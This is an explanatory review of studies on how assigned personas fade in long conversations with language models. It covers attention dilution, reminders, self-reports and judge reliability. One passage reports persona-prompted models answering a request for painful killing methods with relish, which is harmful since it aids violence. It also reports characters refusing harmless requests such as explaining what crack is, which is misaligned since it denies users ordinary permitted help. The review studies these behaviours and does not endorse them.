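An open-weight model rated the dialogue replies from 1 to 5 on knowledge (how well a reply fits the character's background), style (how well it reflects the character's personality and values), and in-character consistency (whether it avoids slips such as mentioning that it is a language model). All three scores fell in both kinds of dialogue, and fell faster when the user was asking for help with tasks. The table shows when the changes became statistically significant, meaning that the 95% confidence interval for the difference excluded zero.

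| What the researchers scored | Interviews with the character | Ordinary requests |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity of the replies in the dialogue | Lower than at the start only in the final rounds | Lower from about round 7, with no recovery |
| Answers to test questions about the character | Lower at every later checkpoint | Lower at every later checkpoint |
| Personality profile | Closer to the model without a persona | Closer still |
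| Refusals of unsafe requests | Higher at every later checkpoint | Higher at every later checkpoint |
| Refusals of harmless requests | Higher than at the start | Lower than at the start |

The personality profile comes from the Big Five inventory, which rates openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. The model answered 44 open-ended interview questions in character, and the judge rated each answer. As the dialogues grew, the profiles moved away from the reference values for each character and towards those of the same model with no persona. A separate analysis counted the sets of words that distinguish persona replies from ordinary ones, such as "Gaston" with "fights" for a persona and "As", "an" and "AI" for ordinary replies. By the final round, the number of distinguishing patterns had fallen by 41% (95% interval 36.5% to 45.7%). The persona patterns had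 become rarer and the ordinary patterns more common, as expected if the model was reverting to its ordinary behavior.

The full prompt that assigned the character was still in the model's context window at round 102, so lost text cannot explain the fading. The longest dialogues ran to between 60,000 and 110,000 tokens, depending on the model, and the smallest context window was 131,000. The larger Nemotron came closest to its limit, using 96,000 of its 131,000 tokens, while Gemini's longest dialogue filled less than a tenth of its window. Differences in length don't explain the gap between interviews and requests either, because the gap remained when the researchers compared dialogues with equal numbers of tokens.

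Larger models held their personas better in this study. The researchers sorted the models into three size classes: the smaller model of each family, the larger one, and Gemini. For questions about the character, the judge chose between the model's answer and a reference answer. The researchers estimated that each step up in class reduced the loss in win rate between the first and last round by 17.9 percentage points, with an interval of about 13 to 23. Fidelity in the dialogues also improved with size class. Even the largest models still lost a significant amount, and because the top class contains only Gemini, a closed model, the estimate mixes the effect of size with Gemini's other differences. These results can be consistent with those of Choi and colleagues, since a larger model can be better at following an assigned character and also readier to invent one when nobody assigns it.

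### Side effects on instructions and refusals

Luz de Araujo and colleagues found that models given a persona were at first worse than the plain model at following general instructions, such as converting a number to binary, but the gap narrowed as the interviews went on. In the task dialogues, answer quality rose for a while and then fell. It also fell for the plain model, so the late decline comes from long conversations in general rather than from the persona. These results are win rates and need caution, because the judge agreed with a human rater only slightly better than chance (a kappa of 0.12, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). A stricter test, in which a program checks whether a reply obeys constraints such as using four different conjunctions, showed mostly insignificant changes.

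The refusal results are more reliable, since the judge and human agreed almost perfectly on them (kappa 0.96). At round 0, the characters were more willing than the plain model to answer harmful questions. When asked how to kill someone as painfully as possible, Gemma, playing Lestat, answered with relish. After 102 rounds of interview, it refused. Refusals of harmful requests rose at every checkpoint in both kinds of dialogue, approaching or exceeding the plain model's rate. This is a mixed result for operators, because the model becomes safer but follows its assigned persona less closely.

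The characters started out refusing more harmless requests than the plain model did. Their refusal rate fell during task dialogues but rose further during interviews, moving away from the model's default. Some of these refusals were in character. Gemini, as the teenager Juno MacGuff, would not look up Minnie Mouse's home address because she wasn't "some Disney character's personal assistant". Others dropped the character completely. After the full interview, Gemma's Lestat would not say what kind of drug crack is, saying it was programmed to be a safe and helpful assistant.

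### What a persona says about itself

The easiest way to check a persona is to ask the model about it. Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Personas*, compared models' self-reports with observers' ratings. They assigned seven models, including GPT 5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, personas with strong, moderate or low signs of ADHD, and had each model describe its working day to a neutral listener over an 18-turn conversation. At three points the model filled in a clinical questionnaire about itself. GPT 5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro were also the observers, and each filled in the observer's version from the conversation without seeing the persona prompt. Scores on both versions run from 0 to 36.

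| Persona | Who answered | Turn 6 | Turn 12 | Turn 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong signs | The model itself | 28.2 | 28.4 | 28.4 |
| Strong signs | Observers | 17.5 | 15.3 | 14.0 |
| Moderate signs | The model itself | 16.8 | 17.1 | 16.8 |
| Moderate signs | Observers | 13.2 | 11.7 | 10.8 |
| None assigned | The model itself | 14.9 | 15.2 | 15.3 |
| None assigned | Observers | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.8 |

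The models' self-descriptions hardly changed while their visible behaviour faded. Measured against the model with no persona, the strong persona kept 98% of its turn-6 effect in the self-reports and 76% in the observers' ratings. The two measures are only loosely connected. A model with no ADHD persona rated itself at about 15, almost as high as the moderate persona rated itself, although the observers found almost no sign of ADHD in its writing. The questionnaire names the symptoms and the persona prompt is still in the context, so a model can answer consistently by repeating its instructions. Similarly, a Socratic tutor could still describe its method perfectly in round forty while handing out solutions.

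Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues suggest several reasons why the observers' ratings might fall even if the persona does not weaken. The conversation may drift to topics where ADHD is less likely to show, a neutral listener gives the persona little to react to, and the raters may judge long transcripts differently from short ones. The last explanation has some support, because agreement among the three raters fell from 0.83 at turn 6 to 0.69 at turn 18, where 1 is perfect agreement.

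In a follow-up study, *LLM-Based Educational Simulation*, Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026) had five models play a student with ADHD in either open or scripted conversation. The script kept returning to situations where the trait matters (a lecture, group work and homework) and followed each with two stock questions. This time observers rated only the latest three rounds, so they no longer had to judge ever longer transcripts. Behaviour still drifted in open conversation, but the script reduced the drift by up to 97%.

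This evidence suggests that much of the decline in free conversation happens because the trait has few occasions to appear, and that the model can still show it when a question calls for it. The script changed more than the topic, though, because it also replaced a partner model's improvised questions with fixed lines. A lack of occasions also can't explain why Luz de Araujo and colleagues got worse answers as conversations grew, since they asked the same questions about the character at every length. Their conversations were also much longer, at 102 rounds compared with nine. Another remedy is to repeat the persona's instructions, and *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) compares different timings and wordings for doing this.

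How well a self-report predicts behaviour also depends on the questionnaire. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) gave eleven models a questionnaire and then a task in the same conversation. The tasks measured risk-taking, flattery, honesty about confidence, and implicit bias. Questions about the specific behaviour ("I intend to flip cards carefully") predicted the first three moderately well, with an average correlation of 0.40, which is in the range found for people. Big Five scores barely predicted behaviour on those three tasks, with best average correlations of 0.06 to 0.07. Only 3 of 88 tests of Big Five scores reached significance, two of them in the wrong direction.

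When the questionnaire and the task were in separate conversations, the link between self-reports and behaviour disappeared for flattery, which suggests that the model had partly been acting in line with answers it could still see. Persona prompts made the self-reports more consistent across conversations but did not bring behaviour into line with them. These findings are a reason to give less weight to the Big Five results of Luz de Araujo and colleagues than to their dialogue scores. A judge rated the model's open-ended answers to produce the Big Five profiles, so the character's manner could influence the score, but the answers were still self-reports.

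### What distances and judges miss

Some researchers avoid questionnaires by measuring how far a reply has moved from an earlier one. Luo and Laban (2026), in *SPASM*, ask a persona about its worries, emotions and motives before the conversation, then repeat the questions later. They convert each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists, and compute

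drift(t) = 1 − cos(E(A₀), E(A_t))

Here A₀ is the answer before the conversation, A_t is the answer at turn t, E converts text to an embedding, and cos is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. Drift is close to 0 when the two answers have the same meaning.

The measure is easy to compute and needs no judge, but it records only how far an answer moved, so, like retention, it cannot distinguish reversion from replacement. It also counts legitimate change as drift. The personas in Luo and Laban's study are clients seeking advice on problems such as money troubles or a difficult relationship. If the advice helps, the client ought to worry less by the end, and the distance rises although the persona is intact. The probes are also questions to the persona about itself, so they share the weakness of self-reports.

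Model judges also make errors. Luo and Laban also studied echoing, in which one chatbot adopts its partner's role or manner, as in the experiments by Li and colleagues. They tried a fix that relabels the stored dialogue from each speaker's point of view, marking every message as "self" or "partner". After the fix, human annotators found no echoing in any of nine pairings of models, but the model judge still reported it in 3% to 24% of conversations. With DeepSeek as the client and GPT-4o-mini as the adviser, the judge's results would have suggested that the fix made echoing worse. The rate it reported rose from 4% to 7%, while the rate reported by the annotators fell from 12% to zero.

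Errors like these matter most when they vary with conversation length, because they can then create or hide a trend. Luz de Araujo and colleagues checked their judge against one human rater on 50 dialogue replies. The two scores matched exactly 64% of the time and were within one point of each other 94% of the time. This agreement is good enough to detect a large average decline, but on a five-point scale it can easily hide a small one. This may be why the interview replies seemed to hold up until the final rounds, while answers to questions about the character were already worse at the first checkpoint.

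### The shape of the curve

*The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction* (Reani, Zhang and Tian, 2026) has the largest set of scored replies. The researchers ran 100 scripts of 100 user messages each on three models, with a sarcastic persona, a cold and machine-like persona, and no persona. A model judge scored all 90,000 replies on seven-point scales. The study tracked harm, negative emotion and inappropriateness for the sarcastic persona, and empathy and human-likeness for the cold one. It measured how far each reply's scores were from those of the same model's reply to the same message without a persona. Dividing this distance late in the conversation by the distance early on gives a rough estimate of how much of the persona remained.

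| Model | Persona | Distance in early rounds | Distance in late rounds | Share left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | Sarcastic | 2.78 | 1.16 | 42% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Sarcastic | 2.84 | 1.12 | 39% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Sarcastic | 3.80 | 3.65 | 96% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Cold | 2.71 | 1.96 | 72% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Cold | 2.61 | 2.12 | 81% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Cold | 2.97 | 2.51 | 85% |

GPT-4o-mini kept four-fifths of its coldness but only two-fifths of its sarcasm. Gemini kept nearly all of its sarcasm but lost almost as much of its coldness as GPT-4o-mini did. These figures probably overstate how well the traits lasted. The early distance is an average over the first 33 rounds, when some of the effect may already have faded, and random differences between two replies keep the distance above zero even after the persona has vanished.

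Even with 90,000 replies, two features of the study's design also make the decline less certain. Reani and colleagues managed long conversations with a sliding window, which normally drops the oldest messages, so lost text could have contributed to the decline. The judge also received sample ratings matched to the persona and the stage of the conversation, so it scored late replies partly by comparison with other late replies. Neither feature can fully explain the decline, because Gemini's sarcasm barely declined under the same conditions.

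How much the ADHD personas faded also depended on the model. Between turns 6 and 18, the observers' rating of the strong persona fell by 5.5 points for GPT 5.1 and by 1.6 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. For the moderate persona, Gemini 3 Pro's rating rose slightly. The wording of the prompt made a smaller difference. The observers' rating fell by 4.0 points when the prompt described the persona in prose and by 2.7 when it expressed the same persona as numerical ratings.

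It is unclear whether the decline ever levels off. In the ADHD study it slowed, with the strong persona losing 2.2 points between turns 6 and 12 and 1.3 between turns 12 and 18. If it kept slowing at that rate, the persona would settle well above the level of a model without one. But three measurements are too few to establish a curve, and the raters judged all the text so far, which smooths out late changes. Reani and colleagues fitted straight lines, so their estimates of drift cannot show a plateau. The pattern is clearest in the task dialogues of Luz de Araujo and colleagues, where fidelity fell within the first ten rounds and did not recover in the next ninety. In their interviews, fidelity stayed roughly level for most of the conversation and dropped near the end.

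Averages may also hide what happens in a single conversation. Under the Bayesian account of in-context learning, some conversations should keep the persona while others lose it. There is a hint of this in the ADHD study, where the standard deviation of the strong persona's ratings rose from 2.5 to 3.9 as their average fell. But part of that spread reflects differences between the seven models. Showing whether the persona fades gradually or is lost in one conversation at a time would require tracking each conversation's scores from start to finish.

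## Why prompted personas fade, and what reminders restore

In the dialogues that Luz de Araujo and colleagues ran, the model followed its persona prompt less at round 102 than at the start, even though the full prompt was still in its context. One common explanation is that a prompt of fixed length may get a smaller share of attention, the operation by which a network draws on earlier text, as the conversation grows. Another is that most of the conversation shows the model some other way to behave. A reminder should help in either case, but only the first explanation predicts that it will bring the whole persona back.

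### How attention divides its weight

Current chat models are transformers, networks made of a stack of layers. Each layer contains several attention heads, and each head collects information from the text so far to help predict the next token. The network represents every token as a long list of numbers. From these lists a head computes a query for the latest token, and a key and a value for every token in the context. It then works as follows:

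1. It compares the query with each key to get a score, which is higher the better they match.
2. It raises e (about 2.72) to the power of each score, which makes every result positive.
3. It divides each result by the sum of them all. These are the attention weights, and they always add up to 1.
4. It multiplies each token's value by its weight and adds up the products.

In symbols, the weight on token i is α_i = e^(s_i) / Σ_j e^(s_j), where s_i is the token's score.

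Because the total is fixed, any weight a head gives to a new message reduces the weight on something else. If a head spread its weight evenly, a 200-token persona prompt would get 200/500 = 40% of the weight in a 500-token context and 200/20,000 = 1% in a 20,000-token context.

Real attention is very uneven because the second step magnifies differences between scores. A token that scores 3 points higher than another gets about 20 times (e³) its weight. The last column of the table shows the prompt's share if every prompt token scores 3 points higher than every token outside the prompt.

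| Length of context in tokens | Share of a 200-token prompt, even weights | Share if each prompt token weighs 20 times as much |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 40% | 93% |
| 2,000 | 10% | 69% |
| 20,000 | 1% | 17% |
| 100,000 | 0.2% | 4% |

A constant advantage in attention scores delays the dilution but doesn't prevent it. The advantage can vary, though, because the scores depend on the latest token as well as the earlier ones. An attention head that specialises in finding instructions could give almost no weight to 19,800 tokens of holiday talk.

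The attention weight on the prompt also accounts for only part of its influence. The network used the prompt when it wrote its earlier replies in character, so an attention head that draws on those replies picks up some of the persona from them.

### The prompt's share in real conversations

Li and colleagues, whose benchmark found drift within eight rounds, looked for dilution directly. For each token the model wrote, they added up the attention weights on all the system prompt's tokens to get the prompt's share, π. They did this for twelve conversations and one of LLaMA-2-7B's 1,024 attention heads, the 11th in the 24th layer.

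The prompt's share fell in steps over the conversation. It stayed almost flat while the model wrote a reply and dropped sharply between replies. If the spreading were even, the share of a 200-token prompt would slide from 40% to 29% during a reply that takes the context from 500 to 700 tokens, regardless of who had written the tokens.

The evidence that declining attention to the system prompt causes personas to fade is thin. Li and colleagues measured attention in one head of a 7-billion-parameter model, but they measured drift in the 70-billion version and in GPT-3.5. They say the attention measurement shows only that the two declines occur together. They also compared the 7-billion model before and after training on human feedback, which makes a model a better assistant. After training, the system prompt received a larger share of attention, but that share still decayed.

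Their explanation for the steps is geometric. A token's list of numbers can be pictured as an arrow in a space with thousands of dimensions, and earlier work had found that the arrows inside a network tend to point in similar directions, forming a narrow cone. In a simplified transformer, each new token's arrow is a sum of earlier arrows with positive weights, and adding arrows from inside a cone gives another arrow inside it. So if the system prompt's arrows lie in a narrow cone, the arrows for the tokens the model writes stay there too, and the prompt's share holds steady within a reply.

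The user's tokens don't come from this process and can point anywhere. Each one that points outside the cone widens it, which expands the set of outputs the model can reach. Li and colleagues prove that if user tokens pointed in random directions, a little over 4D of them would almost certainly widen the cone to cover the whole space, where D is the number of dimensions. D is 8,192 for the 70-billion-parameter model, so this would take about 33,000 tokens, eight times what the model's context can hold.

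Real messages are not random, so the proof is best read as an illustration. The simplified network also leaves out parts of a real one, and the argument assumes that the attention heads never push an arrow out of the cone. Even if that assumption holds, a wider set of possible outputs doesn't show which are most likely, so a persona could fade without the cone widening or last even when the cone covers everything.

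### Forcing more weight onto the prompt

A better test of the attention hypothesis is to raise the prompt's share and see whether the model follows it for longer. Li and colleagues did this with a method they call split-softmax, which needs no further training. After each head has computed its weights, the method rescales them:

- for tokens in the system prompt, α′_i = (π^k / π) × α_i
- for all other tokens, α′_i = ((1 − π^k) / (1 − π)) × α_i

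The setting k lies between 0 and 1. At k = 1 nothing changes, and smaller values move more weight to the prompt. With k = 0.5, a prompt whose share has fallen to 1% rises to 10%, because the square root of 0.01 is 0.1, and each token outside the prompt loses about 9% of its weight. A prompt with a 40% share rises to 63%. The method therefore gives the largest proportional increase to prompts whose share has decayed most. The relative weights of tokens within the prompt, and within the dialogue, do not change.

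Li and colleagues compared this with two other methods on LLaMA-2-70B, using five system prompts and conversations of sixteen turns. One repeats the system prompt before some or all of the user's messages. The other, classifier-free guidance, runs the model with and without the prompt and exaggerates the difference between the two predictions. Each method has a strength setting, and at higher strengths all three made the model worse at MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. It is therefore fairest to compare how much stability each method adds for the same loss of accuracy.

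In that comparison, split-softmax did as well as the alternatives or better. When the researchers set all three methods to reduce accuracy by about the same amount, classifier-free guidance worked very well in the first round and poorly afterwards. Split-softmax worked best early in the conversation, and repeating the prompt worked best later.

The result shows that putting more weight on the prompt makes a model follow it better, which gives some support to the attention hypothesis. It doesn't show that decay caused the original drift, because extra weight on the prompt could compensate for almost any cause. The method was also active in every reply, so the model wrote fewer out-of-character replies early on and had fewer in its context later.

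### Competition from the rest of the context

Dilution would weaken a persona regardless of what the other tokens contain, whereas interference would weaken it only when those tokens encourage a competing response. Patel, Wang and Fan (2025), in *Deficient Executive Control in Transformer Attention*, tested this kind of conflict with the Stroop task from psychology. The model sees a list of colour words printed in coloured ink and has to name each ink colour rather than read the word, so the right answer for "RED" printed in blue is "blue". Reading the word is the better-trained habit in both people and models.

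*PNAS Nexus* published the full study in 2026, and EurekAlert!'s *AI fails classic attention test* summarises it. When the words did not match their ink colours, GPT-4o named 91% of the colours correctly in lists of five words, 57% in lists of ten and 15% in lists of forty. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy held up to twenty words, then fell to 24% at forty. Lists that mixed matching and mismatched words were harder still, with accuracy near zero on the mismatched words. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 showed the same pattern.

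The models failed only where the instruction conflicted with their habit of reading the word, so length alone did not cause the collapse. According to the abstract reproduced in Neuroscience News' *Stroop Test Exposes Inherent LLM Flaw*, accuracy stayed excellent when the ink matched the word, and the models read the words almost perfectly at every length. Patel and colleagues conclude that transformers cannot increase their control as interference builds, whereas people stay accurate on long lists.

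Playing the character is like naming the ink, and falling back to the default Assistant is like reading the word. The comparison is limited because the task involves pictures, the instruction is never very far back in the conversation, and a persona has no single right answer. Still, the task shows that a model can correctly identify what it should do and slip into a stronger habit as competing material builds up. In a persona conversation, much of that material is the model's own earlier replies.

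Robinette, Hard and colleagues (2026), in *We Are What We Repeatedly Do*, separated the effect of those replies from the effect of length. They gave four open-weight models from Google and Meta an instruction that a program can check, such as answering in bullet points or never using a certain word. They then filled the conversation with up to 49 rounds of ordinary questions and scripted answers, and added a test question. In one version every scripted answer followed the instruction, and in another every answer broke it. At fifty rounds the two versions averaged 4,745 and 4,865 tokens, so dilution should affect them about equally.

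All four models followed the instruction far more often when the earlier answers had followed it than when they had not, and the gap widened as conversations got longer. The content of the earlier answers had more effect than the number of times the instruction appeared. The two smaller models often complied even when the instruction never appeared but the earlier answers happened to obey it, as one would expect if earlier replies work as demonstrations. Compliance was highest when every user message repeated the instruction and every answer followed it.

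### A case where distance mattered more

One of the four models, Gemma 2 27B, doesn't fit this pattern well. Robinette and colleagues tested it further with scripted answers that followed the instruction until one broke it five rounds before the end. The model then wrote its own replies for four rounds and answered the test question. A fifty-round conversation contained 44 answers that followed the instruction before the one that broke it, while a ten-round conversation contained only 4. If earlier replies were all that mattered, the model should have complied more in the longer conversation.

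The table gives the percentage of test replies that complied with instructions about style, such as starting every response with a given word.

| What the researchers did about replies that broke the instruction | 10 rounds | 25 rounds | 50 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 83.9 | 9.2 | 1.5 |
| Rewrote them in the history so that they complied | 84.6 | 25.4 | 20.8 |
| Repeated the instruction in the next user message | 86.2 | 90.0 | 87.7 |
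| Summarised the conversation and restated the instruction | 89.2 | 93.1 | 91.5 |
| Changed the attention calculation | 83.1 | 90.0 | 86.2 |

Repairing the history hardly helped in the long conversations, but repeating the instruction brought compliance back to its ten-round level. In this model, the instruction worked as well as ever when it was near the question and hardly at all from fifty rounds away.

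The results were different for prohibitions. With no intervention, compliance with the instructions about security and alignment, most of which forbid certain words, fell from 65% at ten rounds to 58% at fifty. An ordinary reply rarely contains the forbidden word, so a model that has stopped following the rule can still pass the test.

The last row of the table refers to instruction-guided attention, which is a more drastic version of split-softmax. The network computes attention separately over the instruction and over everything else, then mixes the results:

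a = 0.6 × a_instruction + 0.4 × a_context

The instruction gets 60% of the mixture however long the conversation becomes. Averaged over all instructions and lengths, this raised Gemma 2 27B's compliance from 46% to 83%. In the older Gemma 7B, it reduced compliance from 57% to 41%, mainly because the model often evaded the question. Repeating the instruction helped both models, raising Gemma 7B's compliance to 63%.

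Robinette and colleagues tested formatting rules and banned words, which are much easier to check than a character and perhaps easier to restore. They also put the instructions in user messages and used models from 2024. A model that gives system prompts priority over later text might follow an instruction for longer.

### Does drift settle at a fixed level?

If the prompt's share keeps shrinking and contrary examples keep piling up, a persona should go on fading until nothing is left. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, argue that drift instead levels off at an equilibrium. They compare the model under test with a reference model, GPT-4.1, which receives the same goal and the same conversation. At each turn they compute

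D_t = Σ_y q_t(y) log [q_t(y) / p_t(y)]

Here q_t(y) and p_t(y) are the probabilities that the tested model and the reference, respectively, give to the next token y. D_t, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two models make identical predictions and grows as their predictions diverge.

The researchers assume that D changes from turn to turn by

D_(t+1) = D_t + g(D_t) + η_t − δ_t

where g is a systematic pull that depends on the current distance, η_t is bounded noise and δ_t is the effect of a reminder. The equilibrium D* is the distance at which D no longer changes on average. To estimate it, they regress the change in D on its current value, fitting ΔD = a + bD. A negative b means that large distances tend to shrink, which they interpret as a restoring force, and the equilibrium is −a/b.

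One test of this was an eight-turn rewriting task in which the model had to produce three formal bullet points while the user asked for a more and more conversational style.

| Model | Reminders | b | Estimated equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | No | −0.96 | 1.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | Yes | −1.25 | 0.6 |
| LLaMA-3.1-70B | No | −1.05 | 14.8 |
| LLaMA-3.1-70B | Yes | −1.01 | 15.7 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | No | −1.43 | 20.4 |
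| LLaMA-3.1-8B | Yes | −2.44 | 17.6 |

The regression can't establish a restoring force. If D scattered randomly around an average, regardless of its value on the previous turn, an unusually high value would still tend to precede a lower one, and the expected slope would be exactly −1. Several of the fitted slopes are close to that. The slope of −2.44 implies that D would swing ever wider rather than settle, since a distance 1 point above the equilibrium would lead on average to one 1.44 points below it, then to one about 2.1 points above.

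The mathematical bound in the paper has a related difficulty:

|D_t − D*| ≤ λ^t |D_0 − D*| + (ε − δ̄) / (1 − λ)

where λ is between 0 and 1, ε is the largest possible noise and δ̄ is the average strength of the reminders. Dongre and colleagues take it to show that reminders lower the equilibrium when δ̄ exceeds ε. But the last term is then negative, and since λ^t shrinks towards zero, the bound eventually requires an absolute value to be less than zero. The authors present the inequality as an aid to interpretation and make no claim that it is a general law.

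The remaining observation is that the distance from GPT-4.1 fluctuated over eight turns without growing steadily. The same happened in a second test, where models played customers of a shop or an airline. But the models played these customers poorly to begin with. An AI judge rated how closely they kept to their assigned goals and character at 2.7 to 2.9 out of 5, and when the distance is large from the first turn, there is little room for drift to show.

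Reminders at turns 4 and 7 raised the customers' scores to between 3.3 and 3.4 and lowered the average distance by 6% to 12%. In the rewriting task, the estimated equilibrium of the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA went up slightly with reminders, although the paper states that it consistently went down.

A falling score with a minimum must eventually level off, so the useful question is how much of the persona remains when it does. In the task dialogues of Luz de Araujo and colleagues, persona scores appear to fall early and then stay low. The ADHD personas other researchers tested were still weakening when their conversations ended.

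### What reminders did in 1,200 conversations

The largest test of reminders, *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, used ADHD personas of the same sort. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen 3.6 each played a student with strong or moderate symptoms who tells a friend, played by another model, about the school day. Each of the 1,200 conversations had 28 turns, split evenly between student and friend. After every fourth turn, four AI judges rated only the latest four messages on 18 symptoms, giving a total between 0 and 54. The judges never saw the persona prompt, and their averaged ratings were highly reliable.

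The researchers compared no reminder with a short reminder and a full one. The short reminder was a two-sentence instruction to remember the persona and continue in a way that reflected it. The full reminder repeated the whole persona prompt. They gave each reminder either after the 2nd, 4th and 6th ratings, or only when the score had moved more than about 4.3 points from its first value.

A separate model wrote the behaviour-specific instruction, but only when the score had moved. It received the persona, the last four messages and a table comparing each symptom's current rating with its first. The instruction was two to four sentences telling the student which behaviours to show more or less of in the present situation.

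| Reminder | First score | Last score | Points lost per rating after the second | Reduction in the rate of loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5 | 7.6 | 2.39 | |
| Short, fixed schedule | 26.9 | 10.9 | 1.86 | 22% |
| Short, when the score had moved | 26.6 | 10.6 | 1.74 | 27% |
| Full persona, fixed schedule | 26.3 | 13.2 | 1.56 | 35% |
| Full persona, when the score had moved | 26.2 | 12.9 | 1.47 | 38% |
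| Behaviour-specific, when the score had moved | 26.6 | 18.9 | 0.32 | 87% |

Every kind of reminder slowed the loss, but none stopped it. Giving reminders only when the score moved had no clear overall advantage over a fixed schedule, and it used at least as many reminders. For students with moderate symptoms, the improvement from the short reminder was not statistically significant.

The percentages describe only the later part of each conversation. Without reminders, the score fell by 19.9 points in all. It lost about 12 of those points over the last five intervals, at 2.39 per rating, and the other 8 or so between the first and second ratings, before any reminder could act. With behaviour-specific instructions, the score fell by 7.7 points, about 6 of them in that first interval. Those instructions mostly kept the persona at the level it had already fallen to, even though their target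 was the first rating.

As in the earlier ADHD studies, some of the early drop may come from fewer occasions to show the symptoms. The study had no baseline without a persona, so it is impossible to calculate retention from these scores.

### How far a reminder reaches

The fixed schedule shows the effect of distance directly, because some intervals between ratings contained a reminder and others did not. When the full persona was repeated, the score fell by an average of 5.2 points over intervals without a repetition and rose by 0.8 over intervals with one. With the short reminder, it fell by 4.8 and 0.6 points respectively. The comparison overstates the contrast, because the intervals without a reminder include the steep opening drop. If that drop was 8 points, the other intervals without a reminder lost roughly 3 to 4 points each, still more than the 2.4 lost by students who got no reminders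 at all. This is consistent with a reminder raising the score only temporarily.

A second schedule gives cleaner evidence. The researchers ran extra conversations with reminders after the 2nd, 3rd, 4th, 5th and 6th ratings. At the sixth rating, this group had just received a reminder and the original group had not, and it scored 4.6 points higher with the full persona and 3.4 points higher with the short reminder. Both groups received a reminder before the seventh rating. The full-persona groups then scored 13.6 and 13.2, although one had received five reminders and the other three. The short-reminder groups scored 12.2 and 10.9. The most recent reminder accounted for most of the effect. The two schedules ran separately, so small differences between them mean little.

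In this study, a reminder's effect lasted only a few messages, partly because the researchers inserted each reminder for the student's next reply only and then deleted it. Only the one reply written under its influence stayed in the context, and that example evidently did not sustain the persona for much longer. The short exchange that Ding and colleagues put into coding sessions had a far longer-lasting effect, but it stayed in the transcript and pushed the model towards its trained character.

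It is less clear that the persona itself is local. Repeating the instruction fully restored Gemma 2 27B's compliance with style rules, but repeating the complete persona prompt did not fully restore the student's symptoms. The last rating on the fixed schedule came just after such a repetition and averaged 13.2, half the opening score.

The judges rated two student replies together at that point, and only the first came right after the repeated prompt. If the joint score is roughly the average of the two, and the second reply scored 7.6, like the replies of students who never got a reminder, then the first scored about 19, still well short of 26. Even 19 is probably too high, because a reply that follows a reminded one is probably stronger than 7.6.

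So distance explains part of the loss, but something in the conversation also weakens the persona even when its description is recent. That makes this persona fairly shallow after a dozen rounds. The student's earlier, milder replies are a likely cause, given what Robinette and colleagues found about scripted answers. The friend's questions may also have stopped giving the student much occasion to show the symptoms. The repetition itself may have had less effect because it arrived as a user message labelled as coming from the system, which a model could give less authority than its real system prompt.

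The model played the student much better when the behaviour-specific instruction told it which symptom to show and how that symptom might appear in the current exchange, which suggests that it had not lost the ability to play the role. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* suggests that drift may be partly a failure to apply a description that the model still has. This fits the earlier finding that models can describe their personas correctly long after the matching behaviour has faded. But the instruction was written from the same 18 symptoms that the judges then scored, so it may have coached the model for the test. It also differed from the other reminders in several ways at once, including its use of the recent conversation and of a second model to write it.

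The researchers did not measure attention, so the study can't show whether reminders work by restoring the prompt's share of it. Repeating the persona gives the attention heads more persona tokens to draw on, but it also adds evidence about who is speaking and a new instruction to follow. The researchers ran DeepSeek and Qwen on their own machines, where someone could record the attention weights. If the persona's share of attention returned to its opening level after a repetition while the score stayed at half, dilution could not be the main cause of the remaining loss. If the share stayed low because the heads gave the new copy little weight, dilution could still explain the loss.

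## What a change of subject does to a persona

When a conversation moves to a new subject, a trait can disappear for two reasons. The new subject may offer no occasion to show it. A Socratic tutor whose student asks when the library closes has nothing to teach, so the reply reads like any assistant's. Or the new subject may bring out a different character, as when a student's distress turns the tutor into a confidant.

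When the student goes back to algebra, a tutor that only lacked an occasion to show its trait should resume it at full strength, but one that became a confidant may not, because its confiding replies are still in the context. Earlier results don't settle which explanation is right. Simulated students with ADHD kept much of the trait when they had regular occasions to show it. Ordinary requests made fictional characters fade faster, but they could have done so either by giving the characters no occasion to show their traits or by drawing them into a different role.

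### Changing only the situation

The simplest test keeps the questions and the length the same and changes only the situation described in the prompt. Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026) did this in *PTCBench* with a Big Five questionnaire that scores each trait up to 60. They told a model that it was in one of six places, such as a bar or a workplace, or that it had just been through one of six life events, such as a divorce or the loss of a job. They then compared its answers with those it gave when the prompt described no situation.

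The scores moved by different amounts depending on the model. Gemini 2.0 Flash gained up to 10 points on openness and extraversion in some places, and Claude Sonnet 4 gained more than 7 on some traits in a bar. GPT-4o-mini typically lost about 2 points of conscientiousness. AutoGen, a software framework that runs the same GPT-4o-mini as an agent, lost nearly 20 in several places, so the text and software around a model can matter as much as the model. Yu and colleagues also gave the models personalities with each trait preset to low, medium or high, and the preset changed how far the scores moved.

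These are self-reports, which predict behaviour poorly, and the prompt instructed the model to take its situation into account. A model that describes itself as gloomier after a divorce may just be following instructions. Still, one sentence about the setting can change the personality a model reports, even when the conversation does not get longer.

### Distance from the default Assistant

Lu and colleagues avoided questionnaires by measuring the network's activations, the numbers it computes internally for each token. They worked with three open-weight models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, and built a scale that they call the Assistant Axis:

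1. They listed 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, wrote five system prompts for each, and had the model answer the same 240 questions under every prompt. That gave 1,200 replies per role.
2. A judge model marked how fully each reply took on the role, and the researchers dropped roles with too few convincing replies.
3. For each remaining role, they averaged the activations over all the tokens of its replies at a middle layer of the network, which gave one vector per role.
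4. They did the same with 1,200 replies in which the model answered as itself.
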